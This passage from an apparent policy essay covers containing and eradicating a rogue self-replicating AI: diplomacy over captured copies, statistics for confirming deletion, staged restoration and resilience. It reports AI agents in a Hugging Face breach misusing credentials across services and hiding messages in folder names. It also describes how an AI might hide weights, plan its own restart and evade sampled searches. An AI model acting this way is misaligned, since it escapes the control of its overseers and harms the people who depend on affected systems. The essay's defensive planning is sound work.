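A government may honestly doubt the evidence. In early 2022 French and German officials saw American intelligence that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and many remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Threatening a doubtful government with sanctions would make the warning look more like a pretext. Responders could instead invite that government's engineers to examine a captured host, or ask a laboratory in a country that both sides trust to repeat the analysis. They could also ask the government to isolate only a few machines briefly, which would do little harm if the warning proved false. A joint public statement by allies, another Chatham House recommendation, would help reassure friendly countries but might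 not sway a rival.

A government that hopes to keep a copy of the AI is unlikely to admit it. It might promise to clean the computers running it but refuse to let outsiders check, or it might ask for the weights "for research". It has a strong argument for keeping a copy if the United States is studying copies it has captured. Offering shared access could reduce the temptation. Scientists from several countries would study the AI in one sealed laboratory, and every country that captured a copy would declare it. Offering access to a safer model of similar ability might also help.

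Pressure could include withholding chips, spare parts and cloud services, or limiting large data transfers from the country's networks. Such pressure works slowly, and Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that about a third of 204 sanctions campaigns in the last century had at least partly succeeded, a figure other scholars consider too generous. Outsiders also couldn't check the result because, as Barnett rightly says, nobody can yet prove that a file has been deleted. If each of 20 governments independently had a 95% chance of deleting every copy, the chance that all of them did so would be only 36%. A realistic aim is to get the government to remove every copy that can reach a network. A copy kept offline in a guarded vault would still be dangerous, but it would not be spreading, and the government holding it would have its own reasons to keep it contained.

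Governments that lack the means to clean infected computers are the easiest to win over. They need technicians, a tested removal tool and perhaps replacement computers, and threatening them would achieve nothing. If cleaning a host cost $2,000, including a visit, cleaning 50,000 hosts would cost $100 million, less than half a percent of the estimated cost of shutting down the American internet for one day. Local staff should be able to inspect the tool and start it themselves, because a government might reasonably suspect that a foreign program was being used to spy on it.

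### Whether the window is closing

Cooperation may also become less useful the longer governments wait. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI even if they all came to want to. He lists 15 ways this could happen and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing an AI that can keep itself running. He considers a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible, since its leaders can change their minds. He says governments should act early because nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance.

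His case is strongest for models whose weights have already spread. It is largely too late for an agreement to contain small, openly published models like the one in Air and colleagues' experiment, because it could not recall every download. There is still time to reach one on large models, because most of the chips that can run them are in relatively few data centres.

How long it will stay open is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, 1,000 chips would be enough in a little over four years, and at the fast rate in 13 or 14 months. Inspectors could plausibly watch every cluster of 100,000 chips in the world, but clusters of 1,000 are much easier to hide.

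Parts of the argument are weaker. He calls the wide spread of AI chips perhaps "effectively irreversible", but chips wear out and fall behind, so a hidden stock would lose much of its value if governments kept track of new ones. The claim is also hard to disprove, because if nobody can see the point of no return, one could say at any date that it was about to pass or already had. His precedent for inspections is the START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites. Those treaties concerned missiles, which inspectors can count, so they are a much better precedent for inspecting data centres than for verifying that a one-terabyte file no longer exists.

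Some of his recommendations would also conflict with each other. He wants governments to sell fewer chips to small buyers and offer them remote access instead, which would keep the hardware in places that are easy to watch. But countries that depend on foreign data centres might then have more reason to keep a captured copy. The American rule of November 2026 also gives Chinese companies less remote access, and so more reason to want their own chips.

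He suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are. This would take little effort and would help whether or not time to act is running out, because responders would need those locations within the first hour. Both governments would probably leave out their military sites.

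## Confirming that the copies are gone and restoring services

Once the copies stop spreading, people who have lost services will want them back. Officials will have to decide whether it is safe to lift the restrictions, even though nobody can prove that every file containing the weights has been deleted.

### Why eradication should come first

Gruetzemacher wants responders to eradicate the copies before relaxing any containment measure, because relaxing too early "resets the clock". At the growth rate of 0.1 a day used earlier, one copy started from a stored file on one server would become 10,000 copies in about three months if nobody removed any.

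A restarted AI might have few copies again, but both it and the responders could draw on the first outbreak. In Gruetzemacher's example of weights hidden across home devices, the AI prepares for containment by writing the prompt that will later restart it, and the restarted system can then study why its first attempt failed. Responders would already have file fingerprints, tested removal tools and contacts at the cloud companies, so a second outbreak should be easier to stop, provided they notice it early.

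A government that can't find the last copies could keep its restrictions indefinitely. Gruetzemacher gives the example of restoring power but leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected. At the earlier rough estimate of $25 billion a day, an American internet shutdown would cost about $9 trillion a year, close to a third of the economy. The AI would probably stay hidden while the restrictions lasted, and Gruetzemacher expects the calm to make reconnecting very tempting.

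His other option is to replace the network and computing equipment, which he thinks would give nearly complete confidence that the copies were gone. But the world buys roughly 260 million PCs a year, so replacing a billion machines would take almost four years of production. Even then, the AI could come back from one old disk in a drawer, especially if people copied their old files onto their new computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would go this far unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

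He accepts that recovery can begin once the AI is contained, though it will be harder while copies survive. Most governments would probably have to restore some services while still searching for copies.

Smallpox shows how long a stored threat can go unnoticed. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. A year later, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. Laboratories elsewhere destroyed their samples or sent them to two approved sites. In 2014, however, staff found six forgotten vials in a storeroom in Maryland, and two still contained live virus.

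Responders would have kept some copies themselves as evidence for investigators. The October practices tell developers to preserve the weights involved in an incident, according to National Law Review. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated its unreleased model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, as The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. A government should list all copies kept as evidence and store them in as few places as possible.

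### What a clean sample can prove

Responders could test machines at random. Suppose they test n machines and find no copy. If a share p of all machines were hosts and the test never missed one, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

p = 3/n.

If tests on a sample of one million machines find no copies, the true rate may still be as high as about three per million, or 3,000 hosts among a billion machines. If the test misses half of the copies, that limit doubles to 6,000.

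Getting from there to zero would take enormous effort. Even with a perfect test, responders would have to check 950 million of a billion machines to have a 95% chance of finding a single remaining host. If the test missed half of the copies, checking every machine would still leave a 50% chance of overlooking that host. Running the test five times on every machine would reduce this to about 3% if the misses were independent, but all five runs would miss a copy hidden somewhere the test doesn't cover.

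Sampling works even less well when copies choose where to hide. Machines with up-to-date security software are the easiest to test, and copies have good reason to avoid them. If 100 million out of a billion machines lack such software and all the copies are on those, responders could test the other 900 million without finding a copy.

Health officials have a similar difficulty with polio, because a country that reports no cases may not be looking properly. They therefore check that it is finding similar paralysis from other causes, which should turn up in at least one child per 100,000 each year. Responders could test their own searches by hiding harmless files on some machines and counting how many the search teams find. This would probably overestimate how well the teams can find the AI's copies, since an AI may hide its files better than the testers do.

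### Better evidence than a sample

Records of copying can show responders where to look, because each copy usually got its weights from another host. If known hosts sent out 1,000 complete sets of weights and responders have traced 990 of them, up to ten hosts are still missing, even if a random sample finds nothing. Tracing can also lead to places that no sample of computers would include. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI eventually found that its agents had used four accounts on other companies' services during the Hugging Face attack, including one as a relay and another to store data. Tracing is weakest for an openly published model, because a copy can download the weights from an ordinary website.

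Responders can also estimate how many hosts they have missed by comparing two separate searches. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. Suppose cloud companies find 800 hosts, internet providers find 500, and 400 are on both lists. The providers found half of the hosts the cloud companies found, so they probably found about half of all hosts, which puts the total near 1,000. The two lists together contain 900, leaving about 100 to find. The estimate will be too low if some copies hide well from both searches, so responders should treat it as a minimum.

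A captured copy might reveal where it stored spare weights and what would restart them. Responders could run it in a sealed laboratory, show it fake news reports that the restrictions had ended, and record which addresses it tried to contact. Any address would be a valuable lead. If it tried none, responders would learn little, because the copy might have recognised the trick.

Monitoring the hardware makes it less important to find every stored file, since the weights do nothing until suitable chips run them. If only 10 million of the billion machines can run the model, finding no copies in a random sample of one million of those would suggest that at most about 30 copies are running. Data centres could check all their large clusters instead of sampling. Home graphics cards are much harder to monitor, and a copy compressed to fit a smaller chip could run on machines that responders weren't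 monitoring.

A government should avoid announcing that every copy is gone. It could say how many known transfers of the AI it has failed to trace and what share of the chips capable of running it are being monitored, and let outside experts check both figures.

### Restoring services in stages

Technicians should begin with the machines that control the others, such as the servers that check passwords and distribute updates. They should set these up on new or fully erased equipment and replace every password and key before connecting them to anything. According to National Law Review, the October practices similarly advise AI developers to rebuild from verified versions of the weights, software and settings, remove any back doors and hidden communication channels, and check that monitoring and shutdown controls work. Developers should also record what risk remains when they decide to restart.

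Rebuilding one machine achieves little while agents are still running elsewhere. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, OpenAI rebuilt the server that its agents had used as a message board, and the agents then began hiding messages in folder names.

Restoring a computer from a backup can let the AI return. A backup made after a copy arrived may contain the weights, and an older one may still have the flaw that let the copy in. An executive at a company that sells protection against ransomware writes in TechRadar's *AI is breaking the prevention first mindset* that many organisations discover such weaknesses far too late, and warns that reconnecting too quickly can cause reinfection. It would be safer to restore only documents and databases from backups, reinstall programs from their makers, and repair known flaws before going online.

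Gruetzemacher suggests starting systems in a diagnostic "safe mode", with special versions for AI data centres, until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Services could then return in stages. The waiting times below are only illustrative.

| Stage | What comes back | Minimum wait | When to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolated** | Hospitals, emergency calls, water and power, on rebuilt machines with no internet connection | 3 days | A copy appears on any rebuilt machine |
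| **Limited** | Payments, email and most websites, with a cap on large transfers | 2 weeks | Copies appear in two places with no known link |
| **Open** | Normal connections, with suitable chips still monitored | 6 weeks before emergency powers end | The number of newly infected hosts rises for three days in a row |

The six-week wait is based on how long organisations typically take to notice an intruder. If they notice half of all active copies within 10 days, the figure used earlier, and half of the rest in each further 10 days, an active copy has a 5% chance of remaining unnoticed after about 43 days. Health officials similarly wait 42 days, twice Ebola's longest usual incubation period, before declaring an outbreak of the disease over.

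A copy of an AI could stay dormant for any length of time, so no waiting period can rule one out. The malware in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting its operators. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *How to operationalize a strong cyber-resilience plan* says the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign reached more than 600 organisations and in some cases went undetected for years.

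Keeping the internet off for 43 days would cost the United States over $1 trillion, and a copy waiting for the restrictions to end would have no reason to act until then. Responders should therefore do most of their observation with services running. They should reconnect machines in groups small enough to clean again if a copy appears.

Officials need to agree on the conditions for reversing the restoration before its first stage begins. A minister who has just announced the return of the internet will be inclined to dismiss a new copy as a harmless leftover. A new copy will sometimes be harmless, so the later stages in the table allow for a single find.

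### How long recovery takes

Past blackouts and computer failures give some idea of realistic times.

| Event | What failed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Spain and Portugal, April 2025** | Both national power grids | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
| **North-eastern United States and Ontario, August 2003** | Power for about 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the United States, with rotating cuts in Ontario for over a week |
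| **CrowdStrike update, July 2024** | About 8.5 million Windows computers | About 97% back online after six days |
| **Maersk, June 2017** | Most of the shipping company's computers | Ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs |
| **Irish health service, May 2021** | Hospital and office systems across the country | About four months |

Power usually returns quickly because most of the equipment is undamaged and engineers rehearse restarting it. The engineers need to talk to one another during the restart, so a government that shuts down both power and the internet should first give them a separate means of communication.

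Malware wiped almost every copy of the database that controlled access to Maersk's network, but by luck one survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline. The Irish health service is probably a better guide to recovering from a rogue AI, because the intruders had been in its systems for eight weeks before they attacked in May 2021. They handed over the key to unlock its files within a week, but restoring everything still took until September.

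A national recovery could be slower still, since thousands of organisations would need the same specialists at once. In a survey by the security company Sygnia, cited in SC Media's *Effective incident response plans elusive for most cybersecurity teams*, 73% of respondents said their organisations would not be fully ready for a serious incident. Sygnia sells help with such incidents, so the figure may be too high. A planner could reasonably expect power to return within days, well-prepared companies within weeks, and many hospitals and local governments only after months.

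### Making drastic measures less costly

A country that can manage for a few days without the internet can switch it off sooner. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience to containment measures. His priorities include food, medicines and power, and he thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe.

In the earlier example, a shutdown costing $100 billion was worthwhile if the threat was at least 5% likely to be real. If food stocks, cash and paper procedures halved that cost, the shutdown would be worthwhile at a likelihood of 2.5%.

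In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and used manual controls to restore power within six hours, although the control centres were still not fully working two months later. Many American utilities were more automated by then and would have found manual restoration harder.

Gruetzemacher also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI from trying to take control by making it less sure of success. Lower costs are a better reason to prepare, since they help even if the AI is not deterred.

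*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by RAND in July, makes a broader case for resilience. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become normal and argues that countries that handle them well will gain a competitive advantage. In his example, a country that adopts advanced AI late but suffers 5% less damage from it eventually overtakes the leader.

The argument depends on how large the damage is. If AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and costs of 97, the leader gains 3, while a country with 5% lower costs gains almost 8. If the leader's costs are only 20, it gains 80 and the other country gains 81, so a late starter would take a very long time to catch up. Jackson also sets aside the most extreme scenarios, so his paper offers little direct evidence about an AI that nobody can stop.

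Several of Jackson's proposals would help against a rogue AI, and most do not require anyone to know who caused the incident. He wants infrastructure operators to maintain ways of working without AI, including manual ones, even if these are less efficient and cost money to keep up. He also wants data centres to be able to shut off one customer's AI without shutting down the whole building, which is difficult now because that customer's activity is hard to distinguish from everyone else's. Local emergency managers should find out before an incident whether they have the authority to cut a data centre's power.

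Fallbacks are hard to maintain. Staff forget procedures they never use, and companies increasingly depend on AI services that they cannot restore themselves. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* describes overlapping outages of two to three hours at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early September. A fallback that gets a company through an outage that short may not last through a month of staged recovery.

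Companies may also invest too little. Jackson points out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that firms would not pay for protection if a careless partner could still expose them to harm. Governments could pay for fallbacks where a failure would kill people within hours, as in hospitals, and require each site to practise working without its network one day a year. Cheaper shutdowns would also be easier to misuse against protesters, so legal limits on ordering them should be in place before their cost falls.
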